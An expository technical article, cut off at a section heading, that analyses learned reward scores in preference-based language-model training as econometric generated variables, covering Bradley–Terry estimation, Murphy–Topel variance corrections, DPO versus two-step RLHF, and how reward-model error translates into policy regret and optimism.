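# Learned reward scores as generated regressors: two-step estimation corrections in preference-based training

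## Why would an econometrician call a learned reward score a generated variable?

Preference-based training adjusts a language model using judgments about which of two answers is better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the judgments to fit a statistical model that gives any answer a numerical score. They then train the language model to write answers that score well. The score is an estimate based on a limited number of comparisons by particular people, but the training that follows uses it as if it were the answer's real quality.

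Economists have long done something similar, because they often need a variable that nobody records. They estimate it from other data and use the estimate in a second calculation. If the estimate is an explanatory variable in that calculation, they call it a generated regressor. The classic treatment of the problem is Pagan's (1984) *Econometric Issues in the Analysis of Regressions with Generated Regressors*. How much the methods that grew out of it can help with language models depends first on how closely preference-based training matches this two-step procedure.

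### From comparisons to a trained policy

Training starts from a language model that already follows instructions, usually because developers have fine-tuned it on written demonstrations. The model being trained is called the policy, π, and it defines a probability distribution over possible responses y for each prompt x. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference policy, π_ref.

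Annotators then read a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. It comes from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants in 75 countries. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The comparison records only that the participant preferred the second answer.

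Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which every response has an unobserved true reward r*(x, y), and the chance that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. Economists call this the binary logit model of choice, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) makes the connection explicit.

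The first step estimates the rewards by maximum likelihood. Writing y_w for the preferred response in each pair and y_l for the rejected one, developers look for the scoring function r̂ that makes the n observed choices most probable, which means maximizing

(1/n) Σ log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)).

Developers usually build the reward model, r̂, by taking a pretrained language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. If the rest of the network stays fixed, it turns each prompt and response into a list of features φ(x, y), 4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The score is then a weighted sum, r̂ = ω̂·φ(x, y), and the first step is a logistic regression on feature differences. In practice developers train the whole network, so this regression is only a guide to the actual first step.

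The second step trains the policy to maximize

E_π[r̂(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how training code applies this penalty token by token, using log-ratios of the two models' probabilities on sampled text.

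This objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, define

π_r̂(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r̂ and substituting it into the objective leaves β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π_r̂). The first part does not involve π at all, and the second is zero only when π equals π_r̂, so π_r̂ is the optimum. It reweights the reference policy exponentially by score. At β = 0.5, one extra point of score multiplies a response's odds against another by about 7.4; at β = 0.1, by about 22,000. A real training run only approximates this solution, but the formula shows where the estimate goes: straight into an exponent, error included.

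### Comparisons reveal differences within a prompt

The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt, and subtracting 2 from the reward of every response to another prompt, would not change the predicted choices.

Rawat works through a small case in which the "prompt" is an engine's mileage and the "response" is to keep or replace the engine. At low mileage the rewards are 1.0 for keeping and −0.5 for replacing; at high mileage they are 0.2 and −0.5. With β = 0.5 and a reference policy that keeps a low-mileage engine 60% of the time, the optimal policy keeps it 97% of the time. Rawat then runs the calculation backwards, recovering rewards from the policy as β·log(π/π_ref):

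| Mileage | Action | Original reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.000 | 0.239 |
| Low | Replace | −0.500 | −1.261 |
| High | Keep | 0.200 | 0.301 |
| High | Replace | −0.500 | −0.399 |

The gap between actions is unchanged in both states, at 1.5 for low mileage and 0.7 for high, but the levels shift. They fall by 0.761 at low mileage and rise by 0.101 at high mileage, which is enough to reverse a comparison across states. Keeping the engine originally earned more at low mileage, but now appears to earn more at high mileage.

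Adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't affect policy training, because the constant cancels in Z(x). It does affect reported scores, so an average of 2.1 means nothing by itself, although the difference between two policies' average scores on the same prompts is meaningful. Likewise, the reward error, δ = r̂ − r*, can change the policy only if it varies across responses to the same prompt.

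The scale of the scores is also a convention. Some models described by Liu and colleagues multiply the reward gap by a number that represents the annotator's reliability. If all annotators share one such number, careless annotators and small differences in quality look the same in the comparison data. Careless choices then shrink the gaps between learned scores, so a given β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

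### An estimate made in one step and used in the next

Suppose an economist wants to know how much expected inflation affects wage growth. Nobody has a record of what workers expected each year, so she first regresses actual inflation on information available beforehand, such as past inflation and interest rates, and uses the fitted values in place of the expectations. This assumes that workers forecast about as well as her regression does. She then regresses wage growth on the fitted values, and the coefficient is her estimate of the effect. The fitted inflation series is a generated regressor.

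Each part has a counterpart in preference-based training.

| | Wage study | Preference-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Unobserved quantity | Expected inflation | True reward r* |
| First-step data | Past inflation, interest rates | Comparisons between responses |
| First-step method | Forecasting regression | Bradley–Terry likelihood |
| Generated variable | Fitted inflation | Reward score r̂ |
| Second step | Regress wage growth on fitted inflation | Train the policy against r̂ |
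| Result | A coefficient | A policy |

The errors also have the same form. If the true forecasting weights are γ and the economist estimates γ̂, her error in year t is z_t·(γ̂ − γ), where z_t is that year's information. z_t varies from year to year, but γ̂ − γ is the same in every year. For a correctly specified linear reward model, the error is δ(x, y) = φ(x, y)·(ω̂ − ω), so every score shares the same error in the weights. Sampling ten times as many responses in the second step does not change ω̂ − ω.

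That mistake is noise, because another batch of comparisons would have given a different one, and a larger batch would tend to give a smaller one. Reward models can also have bias, which more comparisons of the same kind would not remove. The features may miss something that matters, or the annotators may disagree so much that no single r* describes them. Rawat notes that pooling the annotators' choices then estimates a compromise that depends on who did the labelling and how.

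Strictly speaking, the economist's term covers only noise, not bias. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, for variables such as an index of policy uncertainty built from newspaper articles. They write that in the classical generated-regressor problem the second-step estimate is less certain than it looks but still centred on the right value, whereas with their AI-generated variables the estimate is biased. A learned reward can cause both problems.

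### The score is closer to an outcome than a regressor

The name also fits loosely for a more basic reason, which is that the policy step has no coefficient on r̂ to estimate. In the wage study, the estimated variable is on the right-hand side of the equation, where it explains something else. The policy is instead trained to raise the score, or in some methods to fit it, which makes the score more like an estimated dependent variable. Economists call this a generated regressand. Dumont, Rayp and colleagues (2005), in *Correcting Standard Errors in Two‐stage Estimation Procedures with Generated Regressands*, studied wage regressions of this kind and found that a widely used correction understated the uncertainty, sometimes so badly that it produced negative variances.

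The effect of errors in a variable depends on whether it is the dependent variable or an explanatory one. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, restate the standard results for labels made by a language model. When the label is the dependent variable, the estimated coefficient equals the true one plus the coefficient from a regression of the label's errors on the explanatory variables. Errors unrelated to those variables therefore only reduce precision. When the label is an explanatory variable, even purely random error biases the coefficient, typically toward zero.

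This sounds like good news for preference-based training, since the score is on the forgiving side. The policy gradient, the formula behind most second-step training, shows the catch. It gives the direction in which to change the policy's parameters:

E_π[r̂(x, y)·∇log π(y|x)] − β·∇KL(π‖π_ref).

Here ∇log π(y|x) is the parameter change that makes response y more likely, and the score scales that change. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a typical implementation. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, one reward model scores them all, and the training code compares each score with the others for the same prompt before using it as a weight.

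Replacing r̂ with r* + δ produces an extra term, E_π[δ(x, y)·∇log π(y|x)]. Because ∇log π averages to zero under the policy, this term is the covariance between the reward error and the directions in which the policy can move. It is the policy-training version of Ludwig and colleagues' regression of errors on explanatory variables.

Averaging over many responses removes errors that are independent across responses, but a fixed reward model repeats the same error whenever the policy writes the same kind of answer. If every score had its own independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the average error over 10,000 sampled responses would have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the extra term would nearly vanish. But if the reward model gives 0.3 points too many to any response containing a bulleted list, lists still have that advantage after 10,000 responses, or 10 million, and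 the gradient keeps pushing toward them.

The position of the score is plainest in *REBEL* (2024), a method that turns the policy step into an ordinary least-squares problem. It takes two responses, y and y′, to the same prompt, which makes the awkward term Z(x) cancel. Then it chooses the new policy π_θ so that

(1/η)·[log(π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − log(π_θ(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x))]

comes as close as possible to r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′), where π_t is the current policy and η a step size. The reward difference is the dependent variable, and its error is δ(x, y) − δ(x, y′). Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, who build on this update, remark that the learned reward is not the annotator's own and so "can be considered noisy". That word is a little too kind if it suggests an error that averages away. With r̂ fixed, the regression fits r*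 + δ just as faithfully as it would have fitted r*.

Economists have had the same problem with machine-generated outcomes. Gao (2026), in the lecture notes *AI/ML Generated Regressors*, discusses a study by Rambachan and colleagues of an Indian programme that paid people not to burn their fields. A satellite classifier predicted which fields had not been burned. The programme's estimated effect was 0.079 with these predictions as the outcome and 0.148 after a correction based on fields that surveyors had visited, though both estimates are imprecise. The classifier labelled unburned fields "not burned" 53 percentage points more often than burned ones, whereas the difference for a perfect classifier would be 100 points. The uncorrected method therefore recovers only about 53% of the effect, however many fields it covers. The classifier's errors depended on whether a field was burned, which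 the programme changed, so they were not independent of the treatment.

"Generated outcome" would thus be a more accurate name for a reward score, but "generated regressor" is the better-known label for the general problem of treating a first-step estimate as data.

### How much of this language has crossed over

Econometricians already apply the term to AI output. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) uses it for predictions from language models and other machine learning, and Gao's notes show that it is also used in graduate teaching. Researchers on preference-based training borrow less from econometrics and describe the same structure in their own words. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) describes "reward learning followed by policy optimization", and Sahu and Wells describe a "multi-stage estimation and optimization pipeline". Liu and colleagues call RLHF "two-stage" and never mention generated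 regressors, though they list how estimation error passes through optimization among the field's most important open problems.

Some research on preference learning already uses econometric tools for generated variables without using the term. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses how long annotators take to choose as extra evidence about how strongly they prefer an answer. It uses a loss function designed so that small errors in preliminary estimates have almost no effect on the final one, along with cross-fitting, which makes those preliminary estimates on separate parts of the data. But its goal is a better reward model, so it applies these tools only to the first step. Liu and colleagues describe a method called DRPO that applies a similar idea to the policy. Its estimator remains consistent if either the preference model or the model of the reference policy is correct.

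By late 2026, AI judges and automatic checkers supply scores alongside learned rewards. A checker that runs a program's tests or compares a final answer in mathematics needs no first-step estimate, so the generated-variable problem largely disappears. Liu and colleagues point out, however, that such checks capture a narrow notion of quality and leave out helpfulness and tone. An AI judge replaces the human annotator. Developers can fit a reward model to its choices or use its scores directly, but either way the training relies on an estimate of what people would have preferred. If the judge is consistently biased, collecting more comparisons from it measures the bias more precisely but doesn't remove it.

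The team that trains the policy does not always carry out the first step itself. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that developers can use a publicly available reward model instead of training their own. They are then like an economist who has downloaded someone else's expected-inflation series without the data behind it, and so cannot re-estimate the first step to see how much the series might have varied.

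## How does first-step error change the second step in econometrics?

When the economist regresses wage growth on fitted inflation, her software reports a coefficient and a standard error, which measures how much the coefficient would vary from one sample to another. The usual formula for the standard error omits one source of this variation because it treats fitted inflation as recorded data. Another sample of past inflation would have given her different forecasting weights, and therefore different fitted values.

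Pagan worked out the consequences of first-step error for linear regressions. *The Asymptotic Variance of Semi-parametric Estimators with Generated Regressors* (Hahn and Ridder, 2010) extends his analysis and describes typical generated regressors as predictions or residuals from an estimated equation. Macroeconomists used residuals to measure surprises, such as unexpected changes in the money supply.

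### The coefficient survives but its standard error does not

As the first-step sample grows, the estimated weights γ̂ approach the true weights γ, so the fitted series approaches the series the economist wanted and the second-step coefficient approaches its true value. The error in the generated regressor, z_t·(γ̂ − γ), shrinks as the first step improves, unlike ordinary random measurement error, which stays the same size however many observations she collects and so keeps biasing the coefficient toward zero.

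However, the coefficient approaches its true value only if both samples grow. If the first-step sample stays fixed, more second-step data brings the coefficient closer to a slightly wrong number. Her first-step equation must also match how workers forecast inflation. If it doesn't, γ̂ converges to the wrong weights, and no variance formula will show the error.

Murphy and Topel (1985), in *Estimation and Inference in Two-Step Econometric Models*, point out that tests based on the usual standard error are biased "even in large samples", because the first-step error doesn't become negligible relative to the second-step error when both samples grow together.

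The usual standard error is still valid for testing whether expected inflation has no effect on wages. First-step error enters the wage regression multiplied by the coefficient on expected inflation, so if that coefficient is zero, the error doesn't affect the result. The usual standard error is wrong for testing whether the coefficient is one, meaning that wages keep up fully with expected inflation. The exception for a zero coefficient doesn't apply to policy training, because its objective gives the reward score a weight of one.

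Three years after Pagan's article, Hoffman (1987) complained in *Two-Step Generalized Least Squares Estimators in Multi-equation* that researchers often still treated generated regressors as ordinary ones.

### A worked example

Suppose an economist wants to use xγ as a regressor, where x has mean zero and variance one and γ is 1. She doesn't know γ, so she estimates it from 400 observations with unit-variance noise. The standard error of γ̂ is 1/√400 = 0.05.

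She then collects 10,000 separate observations of an outcome y = b·xγ + e, where the true coefficient b is 1 and e has variance one. Regressing y on xγ̂ gives

b̂ = (1/γ̂)·(Σxy / Σx²).

If the first step gave γ̂ = 1.05, b̂ would be close to 1/1.05, or 0.952. The naive standard error is about 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the estimate would be about five standard errors from the true value of 1, and the economist would wrongly reject that value.

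For small errors in γ̂, the correct variance has two parts:

Var(b̂) ≈ Var(e)/(Nγ²) + b²·Var(γ̂)/γ² = 0.0001 + 0.0025 = 0.0026,

where N is the number of second-step observations. The corrected standard error is the square root, about 0.051. A naive 95% interval would contain the true coefficient only about 30% of the time. The b² in the formula is also the reason the test of zero works: at b = 0 the second part vanishes, and at b = 0.1 it raises the standard error only from 0.010 to 0.011.

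More second-step data reduces only the first part:

| First-step observations | Second-step observations | Naive standard error | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| 400 | 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.050 |
| 400 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.050 |
| 1,600 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.027 |

A hundred times as much second-step data cuts the naive standard error to a tenth of its original size but barely changes the real uncertainty. Another 1,200 first-step observations nearly halve the real uncertainty. Policy training resembles the third row because comparisons take annotators' time, while the policy can generate as many responses as the developers have computing power to score. Those responses contain no new evidence about what people prefer.

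The correction changes only the reported uncertainty. In the case where γ̂ is 1.05, the estimate is 0.952 with or without the correction, but the 95% interval widens from roughly 0.93–0.97 to 0.85–1.05. Likewise, attaching a correct standard error to a policy's average score doesn't change the policy. To change it, developers would have to include the variance in the training objective, as some penalties do.

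### The Murphy–Topel formula

Murphy and Topel extended the correction to a wide range of two-step models. Hardin (2002), in *The robust variance estimator for two-stage models*, writes their variance for the second-step estimate as

V₂ + V₂·(C V₁ Cᵀ − R V₁ Cᵀ − C V₁ Rᵀ)·V₂.

Each letter is a matrix in general and a single number in the worked example.

| Term | Meaning | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
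| V₁ | Variance of the first-step estimate | 0.0025 |
| V₂ | Usual variance of the second-step estimate, ignoring the first step | 0.0001 |
| C | How strongly the second step's fitting equation responds to the first-step estimate | 10,000 |
| R | How far chance errors in the two steps' fitting equations move together | 0 |

V₂·C is the rate at which first-step error passes into the second-step estimate. Here it is 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1, so an error of 0.05 in γ̂ moves b̂ by about 0.05. Squaring this rate and multiplying by V₁ gives the 0.0025 from before.

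R matters when both steps use the same observations. Depending on its sign, it can make the corrected variance larger or smaller than the naive one. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Policy-Dependent Optimization Response* (2022) notes that estimating the first step increases the second-step variance when the chance errors are unrelated. *Simpler standard errors for two-stage optimization estimators* (Terza, 2016) shows that the R terms drop out whenever the second step uses maximum likelihood or nonlinear least squares, the most common methods. The corrected variance is then the usual second-step variance plus the variance carried over from the first step. The R terms should also drop out in policy training, because the randomness in sampled responses is independent of the annotators' choices.

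The size of the correction varies a great deal. Hardin uses data on 100 credit card applicants. The first step predicts each applicant's chance of acceptance, and the second uses that prediction, among other variables, to explain the number of negative reports on the applicant's credit record. The correction leaves the coefficient on the predicted chance at 4.63 but raises its standard error from 3.66 to 10.83. It also moves the coefficient on monthly spending, which is observed rather than predicted, from 3.4 standard errors below zero to 1.6, so it is no longer statistically significant. The corrections are rough in such a small sample. A more robust version of the formula puts the spending coefficient at 2.3 standard errors below zero, which is significant at the usual 5% level.

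The effect is much smaller in Terza's example, a study of smoking during pregnancy and birthweight, where leaving out the correction distorts the test statistics by nearly 9% on average. The size of the effect depends on how precise the first step is and how heavily the second step relies on it.

### Resampling and stacking

The bootstrap makes the same correction by repeating both steps on resampled data. In each round, the economist samples her first-step data with replacement, re-estimates γ, rebuilds the generated variable, resamples the second-step data and reruns the regression. She does this several hundred times and uses the spread of the coefficients as the standard error. She has to repeat the first step every time, because resampling only the second-step data would give the uncorrected standard error. Terza reports that applied researchers often bootstrap, or else publish the uncorrected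 output. For a language model, each round would mean training a new reward model and a new policy.

Another approach is to treat the two steps as one system. Each step's estimate solves a moment condition, an equation that sets some average over the data to zero. Stacking these equations and applying the ordinary variance formula for a joint system produces the correction automatically. Hardin recommends a version of this method because it needs no complete probability model for either step. Econometricians still use both approaches. *Poisson Regression under Multivariate Sample Selection* (2026) stacks its two steps, and *Plausibly Exogenous Instruments in Probit Models* (2026) uses the Murphy–Topel variance.

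Stacking also shows when no correction is necessary. The second step's condition can be written as an average of g(z, θ, γ), where z is the data, θ is the parameter of interest and γ comes from the first step. In *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, Whitney Newey and Daniel McFadden explain that if the expected derivative of g with respect to γ is zero, the second-step variance is the same as if γ were known. Their rule of thumb is that this holds when the second step's estimate would be right in large samples even if the first step were wrong. In weighted least squares, for instance, poorly chosen weights make the estimate less precise, but it still converges to the true value, so estimating the weights adds no first-order error.

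A reward model fails that test because an error in the reward generally changes the policy. Cross-fitting is usually part of an attempt to redesign the second step so that it passes.

### First steps without a fixed formula

Pagan's first step estimated a short list of coefficients. Hahn and Ridder allow a nonparametric first step, in which the data determine the shape of the relationship as well as its coefficients. Their second step is also a nonparametric regression, and a third step uses it to compute the quantity of interest.

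Hahn and Ridder show that the first-step estimate can affect the result in two ways. It changes the relationship that the second step estimates and the values at which the economist evaluates that relationship. In the scalar example, an estimate of γ̂ = 1.05 makes the regressor 5% too large and the coefficient about 5% too small. The fitted value of y is their product, b̂·xγ̂, so γ̂ cancels out. They find the same cancellation for an average of fitted values in a linear model. In general, though, the two effects don't offset each other, and an analyst who counted only one would get the wrong variance.

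First-step error can be harmless when the second step re-estimates the coefficient on the generated variable and then uses only the combined prediction. The policy step in preference-based training uses r̂ without rescaling it, so a reward model that exaggerates every reward gap by 5% pushes the policy further from the reference at a given β.

Mammen, Rothe and Schienle (2012), in *Nonparametric Regression with Nonparametrically Generated Covariates*, find that first-step error affects their second step only through a local average of that error. Averaging reduces noise, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but it doesn't change how quickly the first step's bias shrinks as the sample grows. A flexible first step can therefore be quite noisy and still allow an accurate second step, provided its bias is small.

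### Does estimating both steps together avoid the problem?

Economists can also skip the separate first step by using full-information maximum likelihood, which estimates every parameter at once from a single probability model of all the data. If the model is correct, the standard errors are too, because they are calculated without treating any estimate as a known value.

Joint estimation gives correct standard errors, but it improves precision only when the second-step data contain further information about the first-step parameters. In the scalar example, the 10,000 outcomes identify only the product b·γ. A change in γ can be offset by a change in b that leaves the fit to those outcomes unchanged, so the original 400 observations still determine γ. The joint estimate of b is therefore identical to the two-step estimate, with a standard error of 0.051.

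If the economist specifies the wage equation wrongly, joint estimation may improve that equation's fit by distorting the inflation forecasts. Murphy and Topel recommend their correction partly for cases where joint estimation is inappropriate or too difficult to compute.

### DPO as a one-step method

Preference-based training has its own one-step method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from the exact solution of the policy objective, in which the reward equals β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry model cancels the constant. Developers can then choose the policy directly, by maximizing

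Σ log σ( β·log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

This is the reward model's likelihood with the score replaced by the policy's log-ratio, called the implicit reward. There is no separate reward model, so there is no generated variable. But the comparisons are still the only evidence about r*, and their noise now directly affects the policy's parameters.

In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the policy reweights the reference by the exponential of a weighted sum of the same features. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that RLHF and DPO then have the same weights to learn and need the same amount of data. As in the scalar example, combining the steps neither adds nor removes information.

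The routes give different results when the policy can't represent every reward function. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so some reward functions match no policy it can learn. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO then picks the closest available implicit reward, and that "closest" depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. Similarly, when a statistician fits a straight line to a curve, the slope depends on where most of the points lie.

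This goes badly wrong in a constructed case with three responses, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. The trained policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising the first response's probability relative to the third's lowers the second's.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. Annotators tend to prefer the first, so DPO raises θ to match, reaching 0.5 with β = 2. The second response is the best of the three, but its probability falls from 33% to 19%, and the average true reward drops from 2.00 to 1.88. Training a policy of the same form on an accurate reward model would instead lower θ to about −0.33, raising the best response's probability to 45% and the average true reward to 2.13.

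This example assumes unlimited data that exactly follow a Bradley–Terry model, so the failure is due to bias rather than noise. If most comparisons had been between the first and second responses, DPO would have moved in the right direction. A separate reward model has the same weakness when it can't represent r*, because its best fit also depends on which pairs annotators saw.

Gopalan and colleagues' AuxDPO adds an adjustable term to the implicit reward of every response in the training data. It penalizes adjustments whose average product with ∇log π under the reference policy isn't zero. This average is the same covariance that determines whether reward error affects the policy gradient, so the added terms can fit the part of the reward that the policy can't act on. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy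 rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. The comparison included only one-step methods, so it doesn't show whether AuxDPO matches two-step RLHF.

### When each route wins

Shi and colleagues compare how well the two routes do on the true penalized objective, first assuming unlimited data and perfect optimization. The better route depends on which model is too limited.

| | Reward model can represent r* | Reward model cannot |
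|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

With an accurate reward model, the second step can find the best policy within a restricted class, whereas DPO may produce a different one. If the reward model is the weak part, DPO avoids its errors by not using one. Online DPO, which gathers new comparisons on the current policy's responses, can't always match the two-step method when the policy is too limited. It can beat both the two-step method and standard DPO when the reward model and the policy have the same limits.

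Small experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model followed this pattern. A harmlessness model served as the true reward. The researchers restricted the learned reward model by training only its last block and output layer, and restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks. RLHF did better than DPO when they restricted only the policy, and DPO did better when they restricted only the reward model. When they restricted both, RLHF did worse than DPO, which they attribute to an especially weak reward model.

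With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage over DPO even if both models are adequate. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so at each token it has to account for the rewards of all the ways the answer might continue. This can make the policy's target complicated even when the reward is simple. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which only k of d features affect the reward. After n comparisons, the squared error of the reward model's score differences can fall to roughly (k log d)/n, while DPO's is at least of order d/n once n is large. If 5% of 4,096 features matter, k log d is about 1,700, so reward learning would have a little under half of DPO's error if the constants were equal.

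That result requires an estimator that limits how many features it uses, and such an estimator is hard to compute when there are thousands of features. The practical alternative has a weaker guarantee, because its error shrinks only with the square root of n. Still, when the team trained on 1,000 to 9,000 real comparisons, ordinary reward learning outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

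### Dropping the assumed choice curve

Both routes normally assume that the logistic curve σ correctly converts reward gaps into choice probabilities. If it doesn't, the fitted rewards can be biased no matter how many comparisons there are. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) removes this assumption with a single-index model from econometrics, in which the probability of preferring one response is an unknown increasing function of a single number, the index. In the usual KL case, the index is the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, log(π/π_ref).

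When the curve is unknown, the comparisons no longer fix the scale of the rewards. Kallus avoids needing the scale by limiting the policy's divergence from the reference instead of choosing β. Doubling every reward then doesn't change the best policy.

His most successful method, OSPO, estimates the curve for each candidate policy by regressing the choices on the index, then uses the estimated curve in the likelihood. This is also a two-step calculation, but small errors in the curve affect the policy only through second-order terms. It is close to the case Newey and McFadden describe, in which the first step adds no first-order error.

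Kallus tested the methods on simulated data with ten possible responses and 1,000 comparisons, repeated 1,000 times. With a logistic curve, a true reward gap of 1 gave the better response a 98% chance of winning. In the most distorted version, the same gap gave it only a 56% chance, and a gap of 2 gave it 94%. All the methods did well with the logistic curve. DPO's average reward fell as the curve became more distorted, while OSPO had the highest reward throughout. OSPO's guarantee assumes that the policy class contains the best policy, and this assumption fails in Gopalan and colleagues' three-response example.

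## What changes when the second step is policy optimization?

In econometrics, the second step estimates a coefficient, and first-step error moves the estimate away from the true value. Policy training produces a policy, and the policy's average score under the reward model predicts how well it will do. Small errors in the reward model lower the policy's true average reward very little, but they can make this prediction noticeably wrong.

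### An exact formula for regret

Write the true penalized objective as

J(π) = E_π[r*(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The policy that maximizes it, π*, reweights the reference policy by exp(r*/β). The policy that training actually aims for, π_r̂, uses exp(r̂/β) instead; call it π̂ for short. The algebra that gave the optimum for r̂ works equally well for r*, and it turns the objective into β·log Z*(x) − β·KL(π‖π*), where Z* is the normalizing constant for r*. Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is zero at π*. The regret of any policy is therefore

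J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π*).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes KL-penalized training as minimizing the divergence from π*, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves the identity with its constants. The identity holds for any policy, including one whose training stopped early.

For π̂, the formula simplifies further. Since r̂ = r* + δ,

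π̂(y|x) = π*(y|x)·exp(δ(x, y)/β) / E_π*[exp(δ/β)].

The reward error reweights π* in the same way that a reward reweights π_ref. Putting this into the KL divergence gives

regret = E_π̂[δ] − β·log E_π*[exp(δ/β)].

The first term, E_π̂[δ], is the optimism, because it is the average amount by which r̂ exceeds r* on the trained policy's own responses.

### Small errors

The next step is a derivation made here, not a published theorem. If δ is small compared with β, a series expansion gives E[δ] + Var(δ)/β for the first term and E[δ] + Var(δ)/(2β) for the second. Subtracting one from the other,

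regret ≈ Var(δ)/(2β), and optimism ≈ E[δ] + Var(δ)/β.

The mean and variance are over the responses π* would give to a single prompt, and both formulas then average over prompts. Optimism, unlike regret, depends on the arbitrary level of a prompt's scores, so it needs a baseline. The natural baseline is the average score of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt.

In the earlier example, the reward model overrates bulleted lists by 0.3 points. Suppose β is 0.5, and lists appear in 20% of the reference policy's responses and would appear in 50% of π*'s. A policy trained on r̂ would then use lists in about 65% of its responses. The formulas give a regret of 0.0225 and an optimism of 0.135, close to the exact values of 0.0215 and 0.134. If the reward model overrated lists by only 0.03 points, regret would be a hundred times smaller, at about 0.0002, but optimism would be only about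 fourteen times smaller, at 0.0095.

Regret falls with the square of the error because the objective is smooth and flat at its maximum, π*. A small error in the learned reward shifts the policy's probabilities in proportion to the error but hardly changes the policy's value. In Newey and McFadden's terms, first-step error has no first-order effect on the value of the trained policy, but it does have a first-order effect on the policy's probabilities and its predicted score.

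Noise and bias affect the two formulas differently. If the error is pure noise, E[δ] is positive for some batches of comparisons and negative for others, and averages to about zero. Var(δ)/β is never negative, so it doesn't cancel. On average, noise therefore makes the predicted reward too high by about twice the regret. With bias, E[δ] stays the same from batch to batch.

### A Gaussian example

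The formulas are exact when true reward and error are independent and normally distributed under π_ref. Suppose both have mean zero, and their standard deviations are 1 for the true reward and 0.5 for the error. Exponential reweighting shifts the mean of a normal variable by its variance divided by β and does not change the variance. At β = 0.5, the mean true reward therefore rises by 1/0.5 = 2.0 and the mean error by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The reward model predicts a gain of 2.5, but the true gain is 2.0, so optimism is 0.5. Regret is 0.25/(2 × 0.5) = 0.25.

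π̂ and π*, the policies trained on the learned and true rewards, both gain 2.0 in true reward, so the regret comes entirely from the KL penalty. π* diverges from the reference policy by 2.0 and π̂ by 2.5. The extra 0.5 raised only the error in the learned reward, and at a penalty of 0.5 per unit of divergence, it produces a regret of 0.25. A policy trained on the true reward with a divergence of 2.5 would have gained 2.24.

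| β | Predicted gain | True gain | Optimism | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 12.50 | 10.00 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

Halving β doubles both optimism and regret, but the true reward keeps rising. This isn't overoptimization as defined here, even though the prediction grows less accurate.

As 1/β increases, the policy's average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between r* and r̂ among its current responses. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* proves the matching result for a policy that gradually concentrates on its own most probable answers. If the error is independent of the true reward under π_ref, it remains so under π̂, and the covariance equals the variance of the true reward, which can't be negative. Independent error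 of any size can therefore slow the improvement for a given divergence but can't reverse it. The measured curves in which true reward peaks and then falls require an error that depends on the true reward.

### How quickly regret falls with more comparisons

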